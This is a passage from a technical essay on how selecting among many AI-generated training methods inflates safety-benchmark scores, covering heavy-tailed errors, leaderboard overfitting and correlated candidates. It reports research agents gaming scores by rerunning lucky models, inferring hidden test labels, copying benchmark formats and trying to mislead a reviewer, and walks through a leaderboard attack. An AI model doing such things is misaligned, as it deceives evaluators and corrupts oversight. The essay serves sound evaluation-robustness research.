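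The middle scenario would take 100 agents about a week on small models and cost around $110,000 on the assumptions above. A lab could also reach the scenario's n of 10,000 within a year by running a 150-candidate search on the same benchmarks a little more than once a week and keeping the best method overall. Because nobody would need to plan a large search, the middle scenario seems realistic for small models within the next few years. At the 72-billion-parameter scale it would cost about $2.5 million, which a large lab could afford if it had a good reason to.

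There are some signs that labs want to search on this scale. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of parallel agents could in principle do months of human research in hours. Anthropic's summary of their study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says agents might be able to "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise take a researcher with very good judgement. It adds that evaluation could then become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

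The high scenario is more an upper bound than a forecast. On small models, 3,600 agents could reach a million candidates in under three weeks for about $11 million. However, a lab would have to devote all of them to one metric, and it would probably prefer a larger test or a second metric to the last 900,000 candidates. Even with a million candidates, the shortfall would be less than twice that of the low scenario if the errors are Gaussian.

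## What changes when errors are not Gaussian

With independent Gaussian errors, a larger search produces a better winner on average, even though the winner's score overstates its quality by a growing amount. But experiments on language models have found that the winner itself gets worse once the search is large enough.

### Overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an OpenAI paper, studies reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and the researchers checked the gold score of the answer that a small reward model scored highest.

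As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence for best-of-n selection, and an average answer scores zero. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes the losses that eventually exceed them. β was smaller for larger proxy models. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it on searches of up to 60,000.

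The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), then declines gradually because d grows slowly with n: d is 2.0 at 150 answers, 2.9 at 10,000 and 3.6 at a million. If the gold score peaks at 1,000 answers, increasing n to 10,000 loses only 3% of the peak gain, and increasing it to a million loses 22%. With a poorer proxy, for which the gold score peaks at 150 answers, the losses would be 18% and 62%.

Independent Gaussian errors can't produce a decline, so either the errors had a different distribution or they depended on the quality of the answers. The OpenAI researchers mostly attribute the decline to extremal effects, in which selection favours answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Their gold standard was itself a model, so the curves don't measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

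### The winner comes from the tail

The tail of an error distribution describes how quickly large errors become rare. The table compares three distributions with the same standard deviation. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. Student's t-distribution resembles a bell curve in the middle, but its tails shrink only as a power of the error's size. Its tails are heavier when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is lower, and the table sets this parameter to 3.

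| Chance of an error above | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 740 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 140 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 620 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 4,800 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy tail, a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Student's t-distribution is heavy-tailed by this definition, while the Gaussian and Laplace distributions are not, though the Laplace is on the border.

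The usual ways of judging a metric, such as its correlation with the target, average over all candidates and so mostly reflect ordinary ones, but selection depends almost entirely on the highest scorers. The winner among n candidates comes from the top 1/n of the score distribution about 63% of the time, and from the top 3/n about 95% of the time. The top 3/n is the top 2% for 150 candidates and the top 0.0003% for a million.

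*Whether or Where?* turns this into an exact formula. Let u be a candidate's position in the score distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average target value of candidates at that position. Then

expected target value of the winner = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or compressing the metric's scale has no effect.

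The formula also shows when a larger search can make the winner worse. Adding a candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current leader, and the expected target value then moves from Q at the leader's position to Q at the new candidate's. The winner can therefore get worse as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that among high scorers, those with even higher scores are worse on average. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the winner's expected target value does the same as n grows, and the best place to stop is the first n at which another candidate no longer helps.

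### Gaussian, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

A very high score can come from a good candidate or from a large error. If the target is bounded, as a pass rate is, even the best candidate needs a large error to reach an extreme score, though a slightly smaller one than a bad candidate needs. The score is therefore evidence of a good candidate only to the extent that the larger error is rarer than the smaller one.

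Suppose half the candidates are good, with a target value of 1, and half are bad, with a target value of 0. Each score is the target value plus an error that is independent of quality and has a standard deviation of 1.73. To score 10, a good candidate needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 10. With Gaussian errors, an error of 9 is 24 times as likely as an error of 10, so 96% of candidates with that score are good. With Laplace errors, it is 2.3 times as likely, and 69% are good. With Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom), it is 1.5 times as likely, and 60% are good.

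At a score of 20, the Gaussian ratio has grown to 665, so the candidate is almost certainly good. The Laplace ratio is still 2.3, because an exponential tail shrinks by the same factor with each additional point. The Student-t ratio has fallen to 1.2 and approaches 1 as scores rise. With Student-t errors, an extreme score is therefore almost no evidence of quality, since almost any candidate could have reached it with a large enough error.

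*Whether or Where?* contains a proof of the general result for a bounded target and independent errors. As n grows, the winner's expected target value approaches the best possible value if errors are Gaussian. With Laplace errors it levels off between the average and the best. With Student-t errors it returns to the average candidate's value, so a huge search ends up no better than a random pick. Applied to the example, the theory gives these chances that the winner is good:

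| Candidates scored (n) | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 72% | 69% | 72% |
| 150 | 83% | 69% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 69% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 69% | 51% |

At 11 candidates the three metrics are almost equally useful and would be hard to tell apart in a small trial. But selection with these Student-t errors also works best at 11 candidates. Even with 5 degrees of freedom, it works best at only 22 to 24.

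The winner's score also climbs faster with the number of candidates when errors have heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors whose chance of exceeding x falls roughly like e^(−x^θ). The largest of n such errors grows like (log n)^(1/θ), which is the square root of log n for Gaussian errors, where θ is 2. Going from 150 candidates to a million multiplies the Gaussian shortfall by 1.84. The same increase multiplies (log n)^(1/θ) by 2.8 when θ is 1 and by 7.6 when θ is one half. For Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, the largest error grows like the cube root of n, which rises about 19-fold over the same range.

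*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. When errors follow a power law, the score and a bounded target can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. A worse candidate needs a larger error to pass a high threshold, and power-law errors that exceed a large value tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that value. Worse candidates that reach the top therefore tend to overshoot the threshold by more.

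The same paper derives a rule of thumb for this case. If the metric's correlation with the target is ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that minimum share is 14%. Selecting one candidate in 150 would require a correlation of about 0.99998, which no safety benchmark is likely to reach.

That rule depends heavily on the target being bounded. If target values follow a power law with a heavier tail than the errors, the highest scores come from candidates that really are exceptional, and the metric becomes more reliable at the top. Even if the target's tail is somewhat lighter than the errors', the harm can begin only under very strong selection, at about one candidate in four million in one numerical example. But safety benchmarks mostly measure rates between 0% and 100%, so the bounded case seems more relevant.

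### When bad candidates have the noisiest scores

Gaussian errors are safe only if they have the same spread for good and bad candidates. Suppose good candidates still have a target value of 1 and bad ones 0, but errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good candidates and 2 for bad ones. A score of 5 is then four standard deviations above the average for good candidates but only two and a half above the average for bad ones, so nearly all candidates with that score are bad.

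With three candidates, the winner is good 59% of the time, which beats a random pick, but this falls to 47% with ten candidates and about 7% with 150. Independent heavy-tailed errors at worst make the winner no better than average, whereas this kind of error makes selection favor bad candidates.

*Whether or Where?* proves this in general for Gaussian errors whose variance depends on the target. As n grows, the winner's expected target value approaches the value with the noisiest scores, because at extreme scores a difference in spread outweighs any difference in quality. If the candidates with the noisiest scores are also the best, selection works very well.

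*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives an extreme case of this, in which the target has no lower bound and the errors have heavier tails when the target is worse. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every target value, yet the expected target value still falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Checking that a metric is unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad candidates therefore does not rule out harmful selection.

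In alignment research, selection would do harm if the training methods with the most variable scores were also the worst, for instance because crude training sometimes breaks a model in ways that raise its benchmark score. Running a sample of good and bad methods with several random seeds each would show whether one group's scores vary more than the other's, but it wouldn't reveal differences in systematic error.

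### Tests on simulated and real answers

*Whether or Where?* first tests its theory on simulated candidates. It combines three distributions of target values, nine types of error and six levels of correlation between score and target, and follows selection up to 512 candidates in each of the 162 resulting settings.

The results matched the theory where its assumptions held. With a bounded, evenly spread target, neither Gaussian nor Laplace errors caused a decline. Student-t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom caused a decline at all six levels of correlation. Those with 30 degrees of freedom caused none within 512 candidates, although the theory predicts one eventually.

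A more accurate metric delayed the decline without preventing it. For the heaviest tails, raising the metric's correlation with the target from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best number of candidates from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the target.

Twelve further settings used Gaussian errors with unequal variance. Of the six where bad candidates had the noisiest scores, four showed a clear decline in the winner's quality by 512 candidates, and in at least one of these the winner was worse than a random pick. One of these four metrics still had a ranking accuracy of 83%, so it was fairly good at comparing ordinary candidates.

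Results on real answers were more reassuring. In one experiment, a language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored the answers to each set, both with and without the question. In only one of these 16 combinations did correctness clearly decline as the reward model chose from more answers. When Tulu-3 8B scored competition answers without the questions, its picks were most often correct when it chose from 4 answers, and correctness was 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 256. The decline almost disappeared when the researchers kept the normal chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the unusual format may have caused it.

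A larger test used public data with 32 answers per question from four language models. Thirteen reward models scored the answers on five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than average. All six exceptions came from one set of Python programming problems.

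Only one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, clearly improved results before making them worse. Its results were best with 2 answers and had fallen 6 points by 32. Three others were harmful from the start, and using them to choose the best of 32 answers gave a correct program 8 to 17 points less often than picking at random. One of these three had 340 billion parameters, so size did not guarantee a safe tail.

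The wrong programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and they were more likely to run without syntax errors and include documentation. A judge that rewards this kind of polish could make a similar mistake about safety, though the programming results don't show that polish caused the high scores.

These six failures are weak evidence of hidden tail problems, because the reward models involved ranked programs correctly only 39% to 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. An ordinary accuracy check would have caught them. Across all 65 combinations, that check predicted harmful selection about as well as a test of the top scores did. In the simulations, a metric can be accurate overall and still fail at the top, but the programming data contain no clear example of this.

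The distribution of the scores alone was a poor guide to whether selecting on them would do harm. Kwa and colleagues had used Starling 7B-alpha, one of the three harmful models, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found only very improbable ones with modest gains. They took this as a sign that the errors were light-tailed too, but warned that errors in practice probably depend on quality. On the Python problems, however, the same model's best-of-32 choices were 17 points worse than random ones.

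Results also depended on which model wrote the programs. The programs Eurus scored highest were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. A pipeline could run into the same problem if it validates its metric on one family of training methods and its agents then switch to another.

### Defects too rare to see

The public data stopped at 32 answers per question and the mathematics experiment at 256, but a pipeline could plausibly score 10,000 candidates. A lemma in *Whether or Where?* explains why tests of those sizes can't establish what would happen with 10,000.

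Suppose two metrics are equally informative except in the top fraction δ of scores, where one of them has a defect. A search over n candidates reaches that region with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. The expected target values of the candidates the two metrics select can't differ by more than this probability times the full range of the target. When n is much smaller than 1/δ, the defect therefore has little effect on the expected target value.

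For a defect in the top 1 in 10,000 scores, the limit is 1.5% of the range at 150 candidates and 63% at 10,000. A lab could therefore run many searches of 150 candidates, audit each winner carefully and find that selection works well, then be badly misled by its first search of 10,000.

No test of limited size can rule out a later fall back to the average, because for any curve that rises throughout the tested range, there is another that looks almost the same there and falls afterward. Mixing a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into otherwise Gaussian ones can produce such a curve. Halving that share roughly doubles the number of candidates one can score before the fall appears, but doesn't prevent it.

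Some rising curves may never turn, but evidence from 150 candidates supports only a search of about that size. A larger search needs either a larger test or a good reason to believe that extreme errors don't occur.

### What this means for safety scores

All of the experiments on real models select among answers, not research methods. A reward model gives each answer a single score, while a safety benchmark averages a method's results over hundreds of test items, which affects the tails of the error distribution.

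Error from the random choice of test items has thin tails. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, shows that a model's score on 200 independent items has at most about a 1 in 200,000 chance of exceeding its true pass rate by 17.5 points, and at most about a 1 in 70 billion chance of exceeding it by 25 points, whatever that rate is. The Gaussian formula is therefore a good guide to this part of the error. It is a less certain guide to variation between training seeds, because a run that goes wrong can affect the answers to every item at once.

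Averaging over items doesn't reduce systematic error if a method exploits the same flaw on every item, as an over-refusing model does. In practice, a few methods with errors much larger than the real differences between methods are enough to mislead selection as heavy tails would. The errors can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because a score and a target that both lie between 0% and 100% can't differ by more than 100 points.

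The earlier example was a 200-item benchmark with a true spread of 5 points and sampling noise of 3.5. Suppose that one method in 1,000 exploits a loophole that adds 30 points to its score, and that these methods are otherwise of ordinary quality. The rate and the 30 points are invented for illustration.

| n | Target gain, no loophole | Target gain, loophole | Shortfall, no loophole | Shortfall, loophole |
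|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 37 |

A search of 150 candidates has a 14% chance of including a method with the loophole, and the average damage is modest. A search of 10,000 includes about ten, and one of them almost always wins, so the larger search costs far more and produces a worse method. At a million candidates, the winner improves again because there are about 1,000 methods with the loophole to choose from, but it is still no better than the winner of a 1,000-candidate search in which no method has the loophole.

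*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates a case closer to selecting methods. Each candidate was a simple algorithm for recommending content, and the target was how well it satisfied a simulated user over 100 rounds. The metric was the same calculation, except that it underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape what the user asked for. Score and target had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidates. The top scorer got 61,099 on the metric but only 986 on the target, while the best candidate would have got 56,539 on the target. This is a toy model, but it shows that one wrong assumption in an otherwise sensible metric can lead to selecting a very poor candidate.

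In the 200-item example, a gate that caught nine out of ten methods with the loophole would leave about one such method per 10,000 candidates. The chance that a 150-candidate search includes one would fall from 14% to 1.5%. In a search of 10,000 the chance would still be 63%, so the gate would mostly allow a search about ten times as large at the same risk.

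## Adaptive search, where each experiment builds on earlier scores

In the calculations so far, all the candidates exist before the pipeline scores any of them. In the August study, however, the agents shared a leaderboard, and each score could influence what they tried next.

Adaptive search can inflate the winner's score in two ways. The search may tune its candidates to the particular test items, so they do worse on new items of the same type. It may also carry systematic errors forward, because an agent that builds on a method with an inflated score keeps whatever inflated it. Using new test items solves the first problem but not the second.

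### How scores can reveal the test

Suppose a test has k items, and a pipeline scores n candidates that it chose in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one score is far from the candidate's true pass rate. Adding up these chances for all n candidates gives

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2n · e^(−2kε²)

The largest error therefore grows roughly like √((log n)/k). With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 items, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 2.3 percentage points of the truth.

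Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why this guarantee fails when earlier scores shape later candidates. The inequality requires each candidate to be independent of the test items, but every score carries some information about those items. They cite a 1983 simulation in which Freedman selected the variables that seemed to predict an outcome and then ran a regression on them with the same data. The regression showed significant relationships where none existed.

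The error can be much larger than in the non-adaptive case. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. A slightly stronger version works as follows.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are coin flips, so no method can be expected to score above 50%. An agent submits 1,000 random answer sheets. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the best sheet gets about 51.6%. The agent then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which lifts them above 50% and brings the average across all sheets to 50.4%. Finally, the agent answers each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sheets. Because each vote is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, combining many of them gives a more accurate answer. The combined sheet scores about 60% on this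 test but would still get 50% on new questions.

| Random submissions | Test items | Best single score | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | 59% | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 51.6% | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 51.9% | 79% | 50% |

When n is well below k, the majority vote overstates accuracy by about 0.32 × √(n/k). Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. That would give about 57% in the middle row, but the overstatement still grows like √(n/k). Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step can invalidate the guarantee.

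This exact attack is unlikely in an alignment pipeline. The August agents submitted trained models rather than answer sheets, and real training methods differ far less than random guesses do. But an agent could produce a weaker version of the attack by accident if it kept merging whichever models had scored well.

### Feedback that reveals less

Dwork and colleagues also address intermediate cases. If the feedback an agent has received fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories, so there are at most 2^b candidates the agent could submit next. The bound for a list chosen in advance then applies to all of these candidates, with 2^b in place of n. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so it grows like √(b/k).

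A score on 200 pass-or-fail items carries up to 7.7 bits of information, so 150 such scores carry up to about 1,150 bits. The resulting bound on overfitting is over 100 percentage points, so it can't rule out any amount of overfitting, but that doesn't show that the search overfits.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder releases much less information than an ordinary leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Its error grows at worst like the cube root of (log n)/k, however participants choose their submissions. Blum and Hardt simulated their attack with 4,000 labels. An ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the final submission's accuracy, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of the random submissions.

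Running many agents in parallel could weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five agents with separate feedback would therefore need about five times as many items as one. A team could avoid this by sharing a single Ladder that reports only when a member beats the team's best score.

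Dwork and colleagues propose another method, Thresholdout, for cases where a candidate also has a score on training data. It compares that score with the one on the hidden test. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the researcher sees the hidden-test score with random noise added. The number of checks this method can support grows exponentially with the size of the test, as long as the researcher doesn't overfit too often.

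### Why human leaderboards held up

Researchers have reused some tests for years and mostly haven't seen the worst case. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items, and a private one used another 8,400. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was within normal random variation.

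*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two larger studies from 2019. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new tests, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones, which suggests that overfitting to the old tests was not the main reason for the drop.

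Similarity between models is one explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) showed that image classifiers make very similar predictions, which allows a test set to be reused more before its scores mislead. If two models get the same result on 85% of items, only the other 15% can create a difference between their scores. On a 200-item test, the standard deviation of that difference would be at most 2.7 points, compared with 5 points for two unrelated models that each pass half the items, so luck has less influence on which model scores higher. More accurate models also allow more reuse because their scores vary less.

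Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation: researchers may use a leaderboard mainly to check whether their latest model scores well above their previous best. If so, they ignore most of the information in the scores and behave as though they were using the Ladder.

These results are reassuring about overfitting to test items, but they come from large tests. Sampling noise on a 200-item safety benchmark is about four times that on the photo competition's 3,600 public items. A Kaggle competition's private items also measure the same thing as its public ones, so comparing scores on the two sets can't show whether the metric itself rewards the wrong behaviour.

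### Research agents on reused tests

Early results for AI agents looked worse. MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions. Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if their final submissions had been chosen by test score rather than by validation score, which is the score available during the search. This gap overstates the harm from overfitting, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck in those scores, so even a search that didn't overfit would show some gap.

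*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding and tests its cause. The researchers first let agents split the data and report validation scores themselves, as in earlier systems. On 30 competitions, the agents' average position was better than 56.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days of search brought no improvement. The researchers then fixed the split in advance, hid the labels and scored every candidate in a separate system. The figures rose to 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.

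Test performance kept improving over time when the final candidate was selected on the validation items, and selecting on items the search had never used made little difference. If the agents had been overfitting to the validation items, selecting on them should have worked less and less well. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from inconsistent evaluation, such as lucky data splits, rather than from memorising the validation data. They caution that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

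Bertran and colleagues looked for overfitting more directly. They had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and reward modelling. The agents made up to several hundred attempts per task and saw a validation score after each one. Performance on separate data closely followed the validation scores on all eight tasks.

They then tested whether the agents had found general strategies. One model compressed each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), and a new agent tried to reproduce the result using only that prompt and the training data. A prompt this short has little room for details of individual validation items. The new agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 strategies.

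In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. They did as well as, or slightly better than, agents that saw full scores on all eight tasks. A pipeline could therefore hide most of the information in its scores with little loss in performance, at least on tasks like these.

The agents could overfit under other conditions. Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then over 10% better than the result on separate data. New agents working from 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce was a good but imperfect sign of overfitting.

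These are the best available results on adaptive search by agents, but the validation sets were again much larger than most safety benchmarks. The smallest had 5,000 examples. For a set of that size, with yes-or-no feedback, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, theory guarantees an error of at most 2.4 points for the first improved model and 4.7 for the seventh. With 200 examples, these limits would be 12 and 23.5 points, too large to be useful.

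The reproduction test also wouldn't detect a flaw in the metric. A new agent given the short prompt "Train the model to refuse anything that looks risky" could easily reproduce a high score on a jailbreak benchmark.

### How systematic errors accumulate

To see how adaptive search affects systematic error, suppose a training method consists of 30 design choices, such as which data to use and how long to train. Each choice adds a random amount to the method's target value and an independent random amount to its systematic error. Both amounts are normally distributed, with variances that are the same for every choice.

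A pipeline could use 150 evaluations to test 150 complete methods, each with all 30 choices made at random, and keep the best. Or it could work in 30 rounds, trying five options for one choice in each round and building the next round on the best. The second approach is closer to the August runs, in which five agents produced about 30 candidates each, although those agents didn't work in synchronized rounds and could build on any earlier method.

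Let s be the standard deviation that one choice contributes to the score. The scores of complete methods have a standard deviation of √30 × s, or about 5.5s, so the best of 150 is on average 5.5s × 2.65 = 14.5s above the mean. In the step-by-step search, picking the best of five options gains 1.16s per round, or 34.9s over 30 rounds.

The step-by-step search therefore gains 2.4 times as much. The same share of the gain is illusory in both searches, so the shortfall and the real improvement are both 2.4 times as large. More generally, r rounds of q options gain r · m(q), while one choice among rq complete methods gains √r · m(rq).

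The difference grows with longer searches. Doubling the evaluations to 300 would increase the shortfall by about 9% if the pipeline chooses once among complete methods, but would double it if the pipeline runs 60 rounds with steps of the same size.

The table assumes that complete methods have a spread of 5 points in both target value and systematic error. Its last two rows add 3.5 points of sampling noise, drawn anew for each score.

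| Search | Sampling noise | Target gain | Systematic error gained | Luck in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among 150 | none | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 30 rounds of five | none | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| One choice among 150 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| 30 rounds of five | 3.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Without noise, a step-by-step search starting at 50% would reach a measured score of 95% but a true value of only 72.5%. Choosing once among 150 methods would give a measured score of about 69% and a true value of about 59%.

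Noise removes this difference. The options' scores in each round differ by only about 1.3 points, so noise of 3.5 points makes the choice between them mostly random. The search then accumulates both real improvements and systematic errors slowly.

Real pipelines probably fall between these cases. Five variants of one method will pass and fail many of the same items, so the noise in the differences between them is smaller than the noise in each score. Larger tests reduce that noise further. Less noise helps the search find real improvements, but it also helps the search accumulate any systematic errors that raise the score.

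### Why the growth slows down

Shortfalls can't keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, because scores have a ceiling. Agents also tend to find the largest improvements first, and later changes often overlap with earlier ones. For example, a method that already refuses every harmful request can't raise its score by refusing more. Progress can also stop, as it did towards the end of the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model.

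If each choice matters 10% less than the one before, 30 rounds gain only as much as 9.6 rounds at the original size, and even an endless search can't gain more than ten of those rounds would. The step-by-step search still accumulates 1.8 times the shortfall of a single choice among 150 complete methods with the same shrinking steps. Smaller steps are also harder to distinguish from noise, so later rounds contribute even less than calculated here.

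It matters more whether the real improvements or the exploitable errors run out first. The 2.4-fold comparison assumes that both continue at the same rate. If a metric has one loophole and many real ways to improve, agents may exploit the loophole early, and the illusory share of the gain will fall afterwards. If the real improvements run out first, later rounds will mostly add error. The score rises in both cases, so researchers can't tell them apart from the score alone.

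In machine-learning competitions, building on earlier high-scoring candidates can bring large real gains. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared their full system, which modified and combined earlier candidates, with a version whose agents always started from scratch. Both used eight GPUs. Between hour 24 and hour 72, the full system's score on the hidden competition tests rose from 71.8% to 76.0%, and the other version's only from 64.0% to 65.2%.

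A simple search strategy can work well. *FML-bench* (2026), which compares six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, reports that a simple agent that kept improving its best solution nearly matched the strongest agent. This greedy approach worked best when there were many opportunities for improvement.

There is weaker evidence that the August agents benefited from one another's results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a sycophancy run, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of headroom closed. They ran each version only once, so chance could explain the difference. The methods also became more complex during the runs for all ten failures, as one would expect if agents kept adding to earlier methods.

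Errors can spread in the same way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw cases where a bug in an agent's evaluation code gave a perfect validation score on any data, which ruined the rest of the search. Such a bug produces one false winner in a search among independent candidates, but an adaptive search can also build later candidates from that winner, which no correctly scored candidate can outscore.

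### How alignment agents used their scores

The agents in the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues found ways to exploit both the test items and the metric. One agent repeatedly picked the luckiest of many seeds and trained the next generation from it, so each selection built on the last. Because the test items stayed the same, some of the luck could carry over from one generation to the next.

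The agents that inferred hidden test labels from changes in their scores focused on the five items they were least certain about. The Ladder would block this on a reasonably large test, because changing one answer moves the score by less than the required margin.

Other exploits used patterns in the datasets. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming problems, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and learned which groups were more often right. Methods that used these patterns also did well on a second test set, which Wen and colleagues had built from different or harder problems to check for generalisation. The shortcuts were systematic errors, so new problems of a similar kind didn't expose them.

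The slow growth of m(n) helps explain why limits on submissions did little unless they allowed only about ten or fewer. If all candidates are equally good, cutting submissions from 150 to 50 lowers the winner's expected luck by only 15%, while cutting them to ten lowers it by 42%.

The August study restricted its agents more tightly. They never saw test examples, but they saw the combined score and a separate score for each benchmark. The simplest way to exploit those scores was to rerun an unchanged model. Agents also tried to copy a benchmark's format or mislead the reviewer, but rerunning was the only kind of cheating that reached a top three.

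Chen and colleagues excluded the cheating attempts, and none became a reported method. They add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might overfit held-out data or select favourable runs.

Reruns are harmful only because the leaderboard keeps the highest score. If it recorded the average instead, a second run would make the estimate more accurate, and an agent could not expect to gain by repeating a lucky result. Averaging would reduce the randomness from the model's answers and the grading, but not from the choice of test items.

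Banning reruns is less effective, because an agent can change the learning rate by a trivial amount and train again. This counts as a new method, so the rules allow it, and it gives the agent almost as good a chance of a lucky score as a rerun would.

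## Candidates that share the same errors

Two candidates that differ only in a trivial setting probably make most of the same mistakes, so treating them as independent draws exaggerates how much a pipeline can select for luck. But if all the candidates share a mistake, the pipeline can't avoid it by choosing among them.

### How correlation shrinks the winner's error

Suppose every candidate's error is normal with standard deviation s_E, and any two candidates' errors have the same correlation, c. Statisticians usually write such an error as the sum of a shared part and an individual part, as *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) does:

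error of candidate i = s_E × (√c · G + √(1−c) · Zᵢ)

G is a standard normal draw that all the candidates share, and Zᵢ is a separate draw for candidate i.

Assume for now that all the candidates are equally good. G raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking depends only on the Zᵢ. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, uses the same fact about trading strategies. An investor who picks the strategy with the best past results can treat equally correlated strategies as independent ones without changing which of them comes first. If G averages zero, then

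expected error of the winner = s_E · √(1−c) · m(n)

At c = 0.8, the square root is 0.45, so the winner's expected error is less than half what it would be with independent errors. With 1,000 candidates, it is 1.45 standard deviations, which is between m(8) and m(9). By this measure, 1,000 correlated candidates are equivalent to eight or nine independent ones.

| Candidates scored (n) | Equivalent number at c = 0.5 | At c = 0.8 | At c = 0.95 |
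|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 8 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 190 | 15 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 41 | 4 |

Other definitions of the effective number of candidates give very different values. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) divides n² by the sum of all the squared correlations, including each candidate's correlation of 1 with itself. At c = 0.8, this gives about 1.6 for both 1,000 and a million candidates, even though the winner's expected error is half again as large with a million. The ratio describes how much the candidates overlap, but substituting it for n in m(n) would be misleading.

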